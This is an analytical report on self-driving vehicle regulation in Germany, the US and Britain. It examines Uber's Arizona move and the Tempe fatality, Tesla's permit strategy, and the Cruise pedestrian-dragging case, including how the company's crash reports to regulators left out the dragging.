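Germany has had a lot of Level 4 testing but no regular Level 4 service. By June 2024 the KBA had issued 91 testing approvals, ten of them for roughly Level 4 systems. By April 2026 it had approved about 250 test vehicles at Levels 3 and 4, and around 15 public transport projects were running. *China's Momenta wins nationwide Level 4 testing permit in Germany* (Huang, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Momenta became the first Chinese company with such a permit. A testing permit requires constant monitoring by someone on site, so it does not allow the unattended driving that California permits at its second stage.

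Hauslbauer (2026), of a transport research institute, described regular service as imminent, while the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Revolution im Nahverkehr* (2026) gave 2028 as a possible start for the technology. AUTO BILD's *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) reported that the inspection organisation TÜV demonstrated in Berlin in June 2026 how it would test a vehicle for an operating area.

### The evaluations

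Each act required the transport ministry to evaluate it. The Bundesregierung delivered the first study, its *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021), in April 2021. The study must have drawn on very little German experience, since the UN regulation was only three months old.

The ministry was to evaluate the 2021 act after the end of 2023, looking at its effects on the development of driverless vehicles, its compatibility with data protection law and the lessons from testing permits. It does not appear to have published the results, so nobody outside the government can easily tell how long approvals take or what the test vehicles' data show.

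Germany has kept changing its rules. An ordinance of July 2025 allowed a person to drive a vehicle remotely, which the 2021 framework had left out. A law of May 2026 simplified the terms for Level 3 systems.

### Was approval too slow?

Critics of these rules can point out that the government promised regular operation by 2022 and missed that date by years. MOIA, Volkswagen's ride service company, says the United States and China benefit from leaner regulation. The supplier Continental wants simpler monitoring duties. Companies interviewed for a 2024 study by the research institute Fraunhofer IAO thought the qualifications required of supervisors and maintenance staff were too high. Public transport operators complain that an update that only improves comfort could trigger a new assessment of the whole vehicle.

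Defenders reply that the act is better than the earlier system, under which companies relied on individual exemptions. A company that meets the published conditions is now entitled to a single federal permit for the vehicle. In 2025 the public transport association VDV, whose members would run many of the shuttles, called Germany a leader and wanted changes only in the details. The Fraunhofer study found the basic framework adequate but the procedures in need of work.

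The reply is persuasive about legal certainty but less so about uniformity. Companies told Fraunhofer they feared that procedures would differ between states, and *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), from the industry association Bitkom, still called for harmonised approvals, clear responsibilities and an end to double testing. Not every company wanted fewer rules. Volkswagen asked for a requirement that some of the driving code be written in Europe, which would also have burdened its foreign rivals.

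The claim that approval is slow remains unproven, because the KBA's figures cover permits but not applications. Zero permits could mean that officials took too long or that no manufacturer had a vehicle ready to submit.

### Legal and commercial causes

Until January 2021, the law held back Level 3 systems because the 2017 act depended on technical rules that did not exist. Two manufacturers then obtained approval and sold their systems, but dropped them because too few customers would pay for them. The law was still partly responsible, since it limited the systems to motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, which made them worth little to most drivers. Differences between countries were also an obstacle, because carmakers sell the same model in many of them.

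Robotaxis and shuttles operate locally, so a company could in principle make money from them in Germany alone. That makes foreign law a weaker explanation for the absence of Level 4 services. Industry groups also blame the EU's limit of 1,500 vehicles a year for small-series approvals. The limit may have discouraged investment, but it can't have directly restricted the number of vehicles in service when none had been approved.

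Technical readiness probably mattered more. Mercedes and Volkswagen were aiming to launch their first German robotaxis only in 2026. In *Robotaxis in Deutschland*, Kizilirmak (September 2026) observed that German law already allowed robotaxis in principle. Once vehicles are ready, the staffing rules are the legal requirement most likely to slow deployment. A company has to pay for supervisors and daily checks for as long as it operates, and these costs could decide whether a small shuttle service is cheaper than a bus with a driver.

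## Did the laws change where and what companies tested?

A company that disliked Germany's terms had to leave the country, while one in the United States could truck its cars to a neighboring state, as Uber did when it left California in December 2016. The details of Uber's departure make it weaker evidence that strict rules drive testing away than people often take it to be.

### Uber in San Francisco

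Uber began running self-driving Volvo SUVs in San Francisco in mid-December 2016 without a test permit. In a letter of 14 December, the DMV ordered it to stop. Uber defied the order for a week, according to Reed's *State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles* (2016).

The dispute was over whether Uber's cars met the definition of autonomous technology in Senate Bill 1298. The bill defined it as having "the capability to drive a vehicle without the active physical control or monitoring" by a human operator, and excluded driver-assistance systems that lack this capability. SiliconANGLE's *Losing battle over self-driving cars in SF, Uber moves tests to Arizona* (2016) reported that Anthony Levandowski, who had helped start Google's campaign for a Nevada law and was now Uber's vice president of engineering, argued that Uber's cars fell outside the definition. The cars could not yet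 drive without someone monitoring them, and Uber compared them to Teslas with Autopilot, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber moves self-driving fleet to Arizona after program shut down in California*.

Uber had an arguable case based on the statute's wording. But under Uber's reading, the testing permit would have covered hardly any of the cars that companies were testing, because every prototype needs someone to watch it and the statute itself required a driver in test cars.

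On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars. It said it had issued them improperly because Uber had not properly marked the cars as test vehicles, according to Thanawala's *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads* (2016). That reason was narrower than the dispute. Uber withdrew the cars, and no court ruled on the definition.

The permit that Uber refused cost only $150 for ten cars and twenty drivers, as Autoblog noted, on top of the $5 million in insurance. The DMV said it could issue one within 72 hours of receiving a complete application, according to The Register's *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona* (2016). Uber probably cared more about having to report crashes and disengagements and admit that its cars were autonomous.

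On 22 December the cars left for Arizona, which required no special permit (Somerville and Sage, 2016, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*). Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had been promoting his state on social media as an alternative to California (Galvan, 2016, *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona*). He welcomed the cars "with open arms" (quoted in Auto Rental News, 2016, *Uber Ends Self-Driving Pilot in San Francisco*).

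However, Uber already had projects in Arizona, and Fortune (2016) reported that it was unclear whether Uber moved in reaction to California or had planned to move anyway. Uber also returned to California, obtaining a permit in March 2017 to test two cars. California's action certainly determined where 16 cars were that winter, but its effect on Uber's longer-term plans is much less clear.

### What Arizona required

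Ducey's first executive order on automated vehicles, in August 2015, allowed companies to test and operate them with or without a person inside, and companies did not have to apply for permission. The only requirement specific to automated driving was that someone, in the vehicle or elsewhere, should direct its movement if necessary.

A second order, issued on 1 March 2018, dealt mainly with empty cars. A company testing one had to send the state's transport department a written statement that the car met federal standards or had an exemption, could reach a safe stop after a failure, and satisfied the rules on registration, licensing and insurance. The statement was due within 60 days of the start of testing, and the department had no process for checking it. A test car with a person inside had to obey only the laws that applied to ordinary cars. The legislature later wrote the order's approach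 into law.

By then Uber had 40 test cars and 254 test drivers in Tempe, a city next to Phoenix. It had never had to file anything about them with the transport department.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

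| Seconds before impact | The car | The test driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a curve, with a clear view of Herzberg ahead | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent, but holds back its braking for one second | Still looking down |
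| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | The one-second delay ends, too late for braking to prevent the crash | Has not taken control |
| 0.02 | Continues towards Herzberg | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

The NTSB gave the test driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's poor safety management, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs contributed to the crash.

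#### The car

Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified Herzberg at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its test drivers had described people crossing mid-block.

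Uber had programmed the one-second delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash, not just make it less severe. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, because its radar might interfere with Uber's. Volvo's simulations suggested that its built-in system might have prevented the crash or reduced its severity.

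Switching off emergency braking broke no federal standard, because none required it. California's rules at the time would probably not have caught these faults either. They required companies to test under controlled conditions first, but set no standard for recognising pedestrians or for braking. The faults are good evidence that nobody in government was examining how test cars drove, but they do little to show that California was doing this better than Arizona.

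#### The test driver

The test driver was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip and looked down for about a third of it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, and the NTSB judged that this would likely have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Arizona already prohibited watching video at the wheel, as the safety driver did, and Uber had its own ban on phones. She had also been through Uber's training programme, which lasted at least three weeks and included practice with dummies that stepped into the road. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

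The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop monitoring a machine that rarely fails. Nearly every testing law, including California's, relies on a person to watch the system, and that person becomes less reliable as the system improves.

#### Uber's safety management

Uber filmed its test drivers but rarely reviewed the footage. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 drivers breaking its rule on phone use and dismissed nine of them. The company had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

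Until autumn 2017, each Uber car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change increased the demands on the driver and removed a safeguard.

A law could have prevented that change. Nevada's 2012 regulation had normally required a two-person crew. California required only one person, so on the safeguard that probably mattered most in Tempe, it was no stricter than Uber's own practice. It mattered whether a state had this particular requirement, and a general ranking of states as strict or lenient would not show that.

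#### Arizona's oversight

The NTSB recommended that Arizona require every company that wanted to test to submit an application that included a plan for dealing with inattentive test drivers, and that a group of experts review the application before the state granted a permit. Such a review might well have helped, because an expert reading Uber's plan could have asked how the company would know whether a driver working alone was watching the road.

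But the recommendation came with the benefit of hindsight. Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, had no testing guidance before the Tempe crash. It published some in July 2018, and officials told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced it. For tests above 25 mph, the guidance called for either a second person in the front seat or extra training for a single driver. Reviewers probably would not have thought to ask for this in 2016. The NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had examined whether state testing rules improved safety, and that neither California's policy nor Pennsylvania's was necessarily the best.

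Arizona had the power to act after the crash, and eight days later Ducey had the transport department suspend Uber's testing. The state did not change its requirements for other companies, so in November 2019 another company could still test there exactly as Uber had.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 mph. It had applied for Pennsylvania's voluntary permit, as had the other five companies testing in the state, and officials had asked each for more information. Uber badly needed official approval by then and had its self-driving headquarters in Pittsburgh, so its return is weak evidence about companies in general. Still, none of the six left the state in response to a real review.

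### How Tesla stayed outside the rules

Tesla later made much the same argument as Uber, with more success. Its "Full Self-Driving" software can steer through city streets, but Tesla tells customers to supervise it at all times. In letters to the California DMV in late 2020, a Tesla lawyer wrote that the city-driving feature was Level 2 and would remain so after its full release. The DMV accepted this at first, but in January 2022 it told Tesla that it was reconsidering, citing software updates, videos of dangerous use and federal investigations.

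The NTSB regarded Uber's system as intended for Level 4 even though a person had to supervise it, while Tesla sold its system as an aid to a human driver. This distinction is real, but it depends heavily on how the manufacturer describes its own product. Two cars could behave identically on the same street, yet only the one whose maker planned to remove the driver would need a permit.

The classification kept Tesla's supervised driving out of California's testing reports. Tesla holds the DMV's entry-level permit, which allows testing with a driver. The company has reported 562 miles under that permit since 2016 and none since 2019, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*. In February 2026, a DMV spokesperson said Tesla had not applied for any other permit, according to The Star's *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits*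 (2026). Tesla's ride service in California uses human drivers assisted by the software.

Tesla needs 50,000 test miles before it can apply to remove the driver, and all the test miles it has ever reported come to about 1 percent of that. If Tesla maintains that its supervised cars are not autonomous, it can hardly count their miles towards the total.

Tesla has instead pursued driverless operation in other states. By July 2026 it was testing its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, in Austin, Texas, according to *Elon Musk's Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads* (Curry, 2026). The law may be one reason, but Tesla also has its headquarters in Austin. In Nevada, Tesla asked to run up to 5,000 robotaxis in Las Vegas, but the regulator allowed ten, limited them to 45 mph and barred airport pickups, according to *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (Popa, 2026).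 Nevada now places few conditions on testing, but it can still restrict paid passenger service.

California's 2026 rules make it harder for a company to keep its vehicle from counting as autonomous just by labeling it otherwise. When the DMV decides whether a vehicle is autonomous, it may now rely on the manufacturer's demonstrations of the technology, reports from other regulators and media sources, according to the California DMV. If a company tells regulators that its car needs constant supervision and then shows it driving itself, the DMV can treat the demonstration as evidence that the car is autonomous. The DMV does not have to use this evidence, though, and the rules do not specify how much weight to give a promotional video against a company's formal statement.

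### What the studies measure

In 2015 the Texas A&M Transportation Institute observed that several states had promoted their laws as a way to attract the industry, but that it was "unclear if these measures are effective". It is still unclear, as no published study appears to have estimated how much a state's law changes the amount of testing there.

The closest quantitative study, Alnajjar, Ozbay and Iftekhar (2023), examined which factors predicted legislation. It followed 29 urban areas in 23 states from 2011 to 2018, using a fixed-effects logistic regression, which compares each area with itself over time to remove the influence of anything constant, such as climate. According to a summary on Encyclopedia.pub, areas were more likely to get legislation if they had higher GDP per person, more electric vehicles and more freeway driving, and less likely if they had more road deaths.

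These results suggest that the effect of the laws is hard to measure. Robotaxi companies would expect to find customers in rich areas full of early adopters. If such places both pass laws and attract testing, laws and testing will be correlated even if the laws have no effect.

*Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy in the American States* (2024) examined whether states legislate because they compete. It used interviews and comparisons between pairs of states, and found substantial evidence that states learned from one another, with help from intergovernmental organisations and companies. Lawmakers often believe they are competing for investment, as The Regulatory Review's *State Regulation Fosters Autonomous Vehicle Development* (2021) notes, but evidence of their motives doesn't show where companies tested their cars.

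More recent comparisons do not fill the gap. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) reviewed the rules of nine states and the District of Columbia, which were selected partly because they already had testing or deployment. That is reasonable for a guide to the rules, but it leaves out the states that passed a permissive law and attracted no testing or deployment.

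The lack of comparable data is a more basic obstacle. California counted test miles for over a decade, but Arizona and Texas, the obvious states to compare it with, required no similar count. According to Brookings, growth in California's test miles slowed after September 2016 as other states passed laws to attract testing. But a change in one company's plans could have produced the same slowdown, since Waymo alone drove roughly 600,000 miles in California in the 2016 reporting year.

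### Did companies flee California?

Some companies have said that the laws influenced where they operated. Drive.ai, a Silicon Valley start-up, put its first shuttle vans in Texas because of the state's favourable rules, according to Axios' *States are sewing a patchwork of AV regulations*. Companies told Governing that they tended to look for places with the least resistance to commercial service. They may say this partly to influence the next legislature, but the explanation is plausible for a small firm that needs to show investors a working service soon.

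Yet California remained a major centre of testing. By January 2019, the state had approved 62 permits for testing with a driver, while only 16 companies had sent NHTSA a voluntary safety report. A later list from Movemnt had 31 permit holders, but test mileage did not fall with the number of companies, and it exceeded 9 million miles in the last reporting year, according to the California DMV. Waymo and Cruise, which built the largest early robotaxi fleets, tested heavily in the state under the permit rules.

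Companies may have chosen where to test for reasons other than the permits. Waymo, Cruise and Uber all tested close to where they were based. The Manhattan Institute attributes San Francisco's lead to good weather and the local technology industry, and says Phoenix, the second city for the technology, has similarly good weather. Axios' *How AV companies are picking their U.S. launch markets* (2019) adds market size and city layout as factors. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Striking a Balance* concludes that passing a policy will not in itself attract or deter companies.

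The laws probably had little effect on where companies tested when the conditions were easy to meet. California's first testing permit, for example, had a fee and paperwork that were trivial next to the cost of engineers. The laws may have mattered more where a state offered no permit at all. In late 2017, Waymo was running cars with an empty driver's seat in the Phoenix suburbs, when California had no permit for that. But the wide, dry suburban streets were also easier to drive on, so the law may not have been the main reason Waymo tested there. Waymo was also slow to start driverless testing in California once the state allowed it. More than a year after Waymo got its permit, the NTSB reported that the company had not yet begun.

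Trucks provide the best evidence that law can determine where companies test. Until April 2026, California banned heavy autonomous vehicles but allowed lighter ones. Autonomous cars drove millions of test miles in the state, while heavy trucks were kept out by law despite the same weather, engineers and wealth. Companies developed their trucks in places such as Texas. Within four months of the ban's end, Aurora and Kodiak had obtained California's first permits for autonomous trucks and testing had begun, as Dnistran reported in *Self-Driving Trucks Are Already Hitting The Road In California*.

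Both companies chose to enter California, which imposes far heavier conditions than Texas, even though the Teamsters had sued days earlier to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Access to the state is evidently valuable enough to freight companies that they will accept the heavier conditions. Their permits still require a safety driver at the wheel, so for now they have to run trucks without a driver elsewhere.

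## Did reporting duties make companies disclose crashes?

When Uber moved its test cars from California to Arizona in 2016, it no longer had to file the crash reports California required. Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes anywhere in the country, so moving to another state no longer frees them from reporting. Companies have reported hundreds of crashes under the state and federal rules. But in the hardest test of those rules so far, General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, omitted from its federal reports that its car had dragged an injured woman along the street.

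### Two kinds of crash report

From 2014, California required any company with a testing permit to report a collision within ten days if it caused damage, injury or death. The federal order, described here as amended in 2025 (NHTSA, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*), covers commercial service as well as testing and treats serious and minor crashes differently.

| | California's collision report, before the 2026 rules | NHTSA's order, since June 2025 |
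|---|---|---|
| Which cars | Those running under a testing permit | Those with an ADS or a Level 2 system, if NHTSA has served the order on the company |
| Serious crashes | Within ten days | Within five days, if someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deploys or, for an ADS, a vehicle needs towing |
| Minor crashes | Within ten days | ADS only, by the 15th of the next month, if damage exceeds $1,000 or the ADS car hit something or crashed alone |
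| Contents | A form with a written description | Set fields, such as injury severity, damage and whether the system was on, plus a written description |
| Secrecy | The DMV published the reports | A company may ask to withhold the system's version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written description |
| Penalty | Action against the permit | Up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million |

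A crash counts under the federal order if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company cannot avoid reporting by handing control to a person just before impact. A crash also counts if the car touched nothing but allegedly contributed to it, for instance by braking so sharply that another driver swerved into a wall. The reporting deadline is counted from when the company hears of the crash from any source, even a news story it has not checked.

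The first version of the order set stricter deadlines. Companies had to report serious crashes within a day and send an update on the tenth day, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting* (2021). Early in 2025 some people expected the Trump administration to repeal the order, but NHTSA relaxed it instead, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The agency's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, wanted manufacturers to "spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

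The amended order runs until April 2028. In 2026 NHTSA applied to extend its clearance to collect the reports (*Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*), so the agency evidently intends to keep the order.

No published study appears to have estimated how many reportable crashes never reach NHTSA, but the reports it does receive have known flaws. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash with different values. In August 2025 the agency opened an audit of Tesla, which had submitted many reports months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise reviewed its past reports and found four that lacked necessary details, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

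California's rule had a bigger gap, because it applied only to testing. The Cruise car that dragged the woman was running under a deployment permit, so Cruise concluded that it did not have to give the DMV a written description of the crash, and sent only a form about insurance. The state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi rides, required only copies of whatever companies had to send the DMV. On Cruise's reading, then, it did not have to give either agency a written account of the most serious crash in its history unless the agency asked for one.

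### What happened on 2 October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m., a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian at 5th and Market Streets in San Francisco, and the driver fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard but ran her over and stopped. Its software wrongly registered a side collision, after which the car was programmed to pull over out of traffic. It set off again with the woman underneath, reached about 7 miles per hour and dragged her about 20 feet.

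The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and GM hired, wrote the most detailed account of what followed. Its report makes up most of Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024). The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators.

An engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 a.m. More than 100 employees knew of it before Cruise began briefing officials later that morning.

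| 3 October | Who | What Cruise told them | What they saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | The mayor's office | Nothing about the dragging | A video that connection problems disrupted |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | Nothing about the dragging | A video that stopped at the impact; Cruise sent the full version at 1:40 p.m. |
| 11:30 a.m. | The DMV and the highway patrol | Nothing about the dragging | Disputed; the DMV received the full video on 13 October |
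| About 12:30 p.m. | The CPUC, by phone | That the car had stopped immediately on impact, according to the CPUC's analyst | Nothing; the CPUC received the full video on 19 October |
| 3:30 p.m. | San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments | That the car had moved with the woman underneath, once they asked | The full video, several times |

Cruise planned to show the video without explaining it and then answer questions. This worked only in the last meeting, where the connection held and an official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again. Two of the four Cruise employees at that meeting were also seeing the full video for the first time.

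The DMV and Cruise still disagree about the 11:30 meeting. The DMV wrote in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) that the footage ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the later movement only from another government agency. Several Cruise employees recalled playing all 45 seconds of the video. When Cruise showed a different video on 13 October, an official complained and asked what had happened to the nine-camera view he had seen before. The full video had nine camera views, so his complaint gives the employees' version some support. But it does not establish that the video's final seconds appeared on the DMV's screens, and nobody from Cruise described those seconds.

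Cruise's representative and the CPUC's analyst also contradict each other. He said he had offered to show her the video and she had declined, but she stated in a sworn declaration that he had made no such offer. Internal messages written before the dispute support his account. Even so, someone who has just heard that the car stopped immediately has little reason to ask for a distressing video.

### How the written reports left it out

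NHTSA's order required Cruise to send a written description of the crash. The form then in use required "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", which plainly included the dragging.

Cruise had assigned the report to a paralegal, who later said he did not know about the dragging when he wrote the first draft. Two lawyers and a communications director received the draft for approval. The revisions included changing "launching" the pedestrian in front of the car to "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, almost an hour after it sent NHTSA the video.

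For the ten-day report, the paralegal could decide alone whether anything had changed. He asked colleagues whether there were updates on the incident and, in particular, on the pedestrian's condition. One colleague replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no medical news. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and reported that there were no updates.

The one-day deadline is a poor excuse for the omission, since the facts had been circulating inside Cruise for almost eleven hours when it filed the first report. The second report repeated the omission even though Cruise had more time to prepare it. NHTSA's move to a five-day deadline may make other reports more accurate, but it would not have fixed a process in which the person writing the report lacked information the engineers had.

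Cruise also left the dragging out of a written answer to the CPUC, which had requested information on 5 October. In the answer, sent two weeks later, Cruise summarized the crash and mentioned that the car had pulled out of its lane before its final stop. Only the video sent with the answer showed the car dragging the woman.

### Was the omission deliberate?

Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but no proof that anyone had intended to mislead regulators. It pointed out that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours, which a company trying to hide the dragging would have been unlikely to do.

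There is evidence on the other side. One employee recalled that a colleague who attended the DMV meeting said Cruise was lucky the officials had not asked about the car moving. Another heard second-hand that someone had said "we dodged a bullet". *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) also notes that the law firm's clients included GM and that its report contained nothing about GM's internal discussions.

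Ten months after the review, Cruise accepted a harsher description of its conduct. It admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A company may admit to a charge because a trial would cost more, so the admission does not show what any individual was thinking, but it does mean that the review's finding on intent is not conclusive.

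### The penalties

| Who acted | When | Penalty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspension of the deployment and driverless testing permits | The car's behaviour after the crash, and misrepresented safety information |
| CPUC | June 2024 | $112,500 | Fifteen days without a full account |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million, and at least two years of extra reports | Two incomplete crash reports |
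| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000, and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement | A false record |

The DMV suspended the permits 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it received the full video. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, according to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Within days the company paused all driverless operations. It then recalled all 950 of its driving systems to change how they behave after a collision.

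Cruise first offered the CPUC $75,000. In a January ruling (CPUC, 2024), the judge asked why Cruise should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days, and the company raised its offer to that amount, $112,500 in total. Claims Journal (2024) called this the maximum penalty, but that depends on which law the CPUC applied. The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) had also cited a section that allows up to $100,000 per offence. At that rate, 15 days would come to $1.5 million, which Fortune (2023) reported as a possible fine. The CPUC rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024).

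The extra reports NHTSA required from Cruise were probably a heavier burden than the agency's fine. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report its mileage by zip code, its significant software updates, its known traffic violations and the benchmarks it used to decide whether to expand or shrink its service. The general order did not require all of this from other robotaxi companies. The deferred prosecution agreement lets prosecutors revive the criminal charge if Cruise breaks the terms.

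The three fines totaled about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the $8 million that SFist reports Cruise paid the injured woman. Losing the permits hurt Cruise much more. Its chief executive resigned, it cut 24 percent of its staff, and eleven employees involved in the briefings left. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi service, citing the cost and growing competition. The suspension was a major cause of that decision, but the service was losing a lot of money and might have closed anyway.

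### What made the difference?

Officials learned of the dragging from unedited video and from each other, not from the written reports. San Francisco's departments noticed the movement when they watched the video, and NHTSA had its own copy within 17 hours of the crash. The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency, which its order does not name. The CPUC learned on 11 October that the DMV was trying to get a longer recording.

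The duty to report still mattered later because it gave NHTSA two dated, written descriptions to compare with the video. Those descriptions became the basis for NHTSA's fine and the criminal charge. An omission in a video call, with a bad connection and conflicting memories, would have been much harder to punish.

A duty of candour forbids a company to mislead its regulator, whether or not a report is due. The CPUC has such a rule, and according to its 2023 ruling, leaving out an essential fact can break it even if nobody meant to deceive. The DMV could suspend a deployment permit if a company misrepresented safety information. These rules let both state agencies act even though Cruise thought it owed them no collision report. But the rules were already in force on 3 October and did not make anyone at Cruise mention the dragging. Two weeks later, a highway patrol official had to explain to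 Cruise that it had a duty to volunteer such facts.

The DMV's power to suspend permits seems to have changed Cruise's behaviour the most. Cruise's chief legal officer had not reviewed either of the first two federal reports. A week after the suspension, he told staff that the priority was to be "complete and accurate", and on 3 November Cruise filed a report that described the dragging. GM was also pressing for this, so the suspension was not the only influence. It is also unclear whether the DMV would have suspended the permits for the omission alone, since it had found the car's behaviour unsafe too.

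So the power to demand raw recordings uncovered the omission, and the threat to the permit got it corrected. But that threat also gives a company a strong reason to describe a crash as favourably as it can, because it could lose its whole business over one crash. California's newer power to impose partial restrictions may reduce this problem, since an honest report no longer has to put the entire service at risk.

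In November 2024 California's CPUC (2024) also began requiring detailed reports on individual trips that involve collisions, citations or a car getting stuck. The CPUC requires these reports under its own rules, so it no longer depends on the DMV for them.

### Britain's offence of withholding safety information

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company commits a criminal offence if it gives the government false or misleading information about a vehicle's safety, or withholds safety information that it has to provide. This applies both to applications to put a vehicle on the road and to later dealings with the regulator. If someone then dies or is seriously injured in an incident of the kind that the missing information concerned, a more serious offence applies, with a prison term of up to 14 years.

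American law could already punish Cruise, but the federal charge involved an intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. Under the British offence, a company can defend itself by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. A court would therefore examine its internal procedures, which suits a case like Cruise's. A company that lets one paralegal decide alone whether a serious crash report needs updating would have trouble proving due diligence, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

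The more serious offence probably would not have applied to Cruise's omission, because the woman was injured before the company left anything out. It is aimed at a company that knows its cars may drag people, hides this to get approval, and then injures someone. The British government does not expect the full scheme to be in force until the second half of 2027, so no court has ruled on these offences.

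### Waymo's case for secrecy

Information that a company gives a regulator can remain secret. In January 2022 Waymo sued the California DMV to stop it from releasing parts of Waymo's permit application that someone had sought through a public records request. These parts included how Waymo's cars handle certain emergencies and what the company does if a car goes somewhere it should not. The DMV had let Waymo redact the material but left the company to defend the redactions in court. In February a judge in Sacramento granted Waymo an injunction.

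Waymo argued that rivals could use the material without paying to develop it, and that companies would be reluctant to invest in California if the state released their trade secrets. The best argument for secrecy is that it can let the regulator see more. An engineer who expects competitors and injury lawyers to read an application will disclose as little as the rules allow. If the regulator can keep the material confidential, it can ask about weaknesses, failed tests and unfinished fixes.

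Cruise's conduct gives this argument some support. Its executives hesitated to show the full video to San Francisco's transport agency because they feared a leak to the press. They showed it anyway, and this was the only briefing that day that left officials knowing what had happened.

But firefighters and residents most need to know how a company's car responds to an emergency, and a rival could seldom profit from copying that description. Regulators could reasonably protect source code and sensor designs while publishing what the car is supposed to do. Blanket secrecy also protects the regulator from scrutiny. When someone requested the DMV's records of the Cruise crash, the department withheld them as licensing investigation files, according to MuckRock's *Cruise incident (Department of Motor Vehicles)*. Outsiders have had to rely heavily on a review that Cruise paid for and that the CPUC's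 judge had ordered it to submit.

### Did other companies learn from the crash?

Cruise's recall report, which NHTSA published in November 2023, explained the fault clearly enough for any competitor to check its own software. Aleksandar Bauranov argues in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that the industry did not learn from the report. Eight months after the Cruise crash, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier while turning. The barrier hooked onto the car, which tried to pull over, pushing the barrier along and scraping five parked vehicles. Bauranov writes that, according to NHTSA's database, robotaxis have since kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets. He also notes that Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in one school year.

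The examples show that similar failures recur, but Bauranov's essay does not count the cases of continued movement or compare their rate before and after October 2023. Some movement after a collision is sensible, since a car that stops in a fast lane can cause another crash. Waymo provides more than 95 percent of American robotaxi rides, by Bauranov's figure, so many repeated incidents are probably one company repeating its own mistakes, as the school bus cases certainly are.

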